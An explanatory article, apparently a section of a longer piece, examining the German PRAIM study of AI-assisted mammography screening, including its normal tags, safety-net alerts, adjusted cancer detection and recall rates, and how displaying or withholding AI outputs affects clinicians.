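The PRAIM study tested withholding in routine breast cancer screening at 12 German sites. It followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists from July 2021 to February 2023, as reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). The software came from Vara, a Berlin company whose staff co-wrote the paper.

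Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests. The software gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 and uses only the two ends of the scale:

- **Very low scores:** The examination carries a "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist. This applied to 56.7% of examinations.
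- **Very high scores:** The radiologist first reads the images without help. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious, an alert marks the area of concern and asks for a second look. About 1.5% of examinations scored this high.
- **Scores in between:** The radiologist sees neither a tag nor an alert. This was the case for about 42% of examinations.

The developers had set both cut-offs on earlier German data, aiming for about 60% and 1.5%, so coverage in practice was close to these targets.

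After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. About 0.6 of the extra cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have become invasive. The increase in invasive cancers alone could have been due to chance. Only longer follow-up can show how many of the extra diagnoses benefited the women.

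The adjustment matters because women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and they could already see the "normal" tag in the worklist when they chose. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. As a result, the comparison group ended up with more of the harder cases. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and give more weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group.

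Before adjustment, the software group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the comparison group. The finding that recalls did not increase therefore depends entirely on the adjustment. It passed several checks, including one with a placebo in place of the software, but a randomized trial would be stronger evidence.

The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the software group. The alert could therefore account for most of the gain. The researchers don't yet know how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

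### Less attention to cases without a warning

A flag that directs attention to some cases may take it away from others. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with a "normal" tag, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for those with an alert. Part of this difference is reasonable, since normal images are easier to read. The researchers couldn't measure reading times without the software, so they can't say how much the tag itself shortened reading.

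The published counts allow a rough check on whether radiologists missed more in the tagged examinations. The software scored every examination, including those in the comparison group.

| Examinations the software rated normal | Read with the software | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
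| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists who used the software were just as likely to question a tagged examination, which suggests that they didn't dismiss these cases without checking them. But they found cancer in only 20 tagged examinations, compared with about 36 expected at the comparison group's rate. The difference is near the limit of what chance could explain, and these counts are unadjusted. Even if the tag caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alert led to the diagnosis of 204.

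### Hiding the answer, adding a warning or showing the score

The respiratory study also provides evidence about showing scores, because clinicians who saw every prediction saw it as a number from 0 to 100. Wrong predictions still lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points. However, the scores were a poor guide to the model's uncertainty, because the researchers had rescaled its output separately for each condition so that 50 marked the line between "unlikely" and "likely". A score of 60 therefore didn't mean a 60% chance of disease. A calibrated probability might work better, especially with practice, since Jabbour and colleagues cite evidence that people can learn from experience how far to trust an AI.

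When software shows doubtful answers with a warning instead of withholding them, clinicians keep the correct answers but also see the wrong ones. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which statements of uncertainty made people rely less on an AI when looking up information. They also cite a study in which large numbers of recommendations from clinical software led to "alert fatigue", and clinicians accepted fewer of them. PRAIM's alert appeared in under 1% of the examinations read with the software. The sleep-staging software of Patanaik and colleagues flagged 12% of epochs, which demands much more of a technician's attention.

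The timing of the display may matter as much as its content. PRAIM's radiologists recorded their own judgment before any alert appeared, so the alert could raise a new suspicion but couldn't influence the first reading. A sleep clinic could do the same by asking the technician to stage each flagged epoch before seeing the model's choice, then look again if the stages differ. This takes longer than correcting a stage already on the screen, so it suits a small number of flagged epochs better than a whole night.

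The message can also say why the model withheld its answer. "Electrode loose" and "N2 and N3 about equally likely" call for different actions, and clinicians are unlikely to mistake either for a finding that nothing is wrong. It is unclear whether such wording would prevent the missed treatments seen in the respiratory study. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning flagged recordings to different displays and comparing missed diagnoses as well as overall accuracy.
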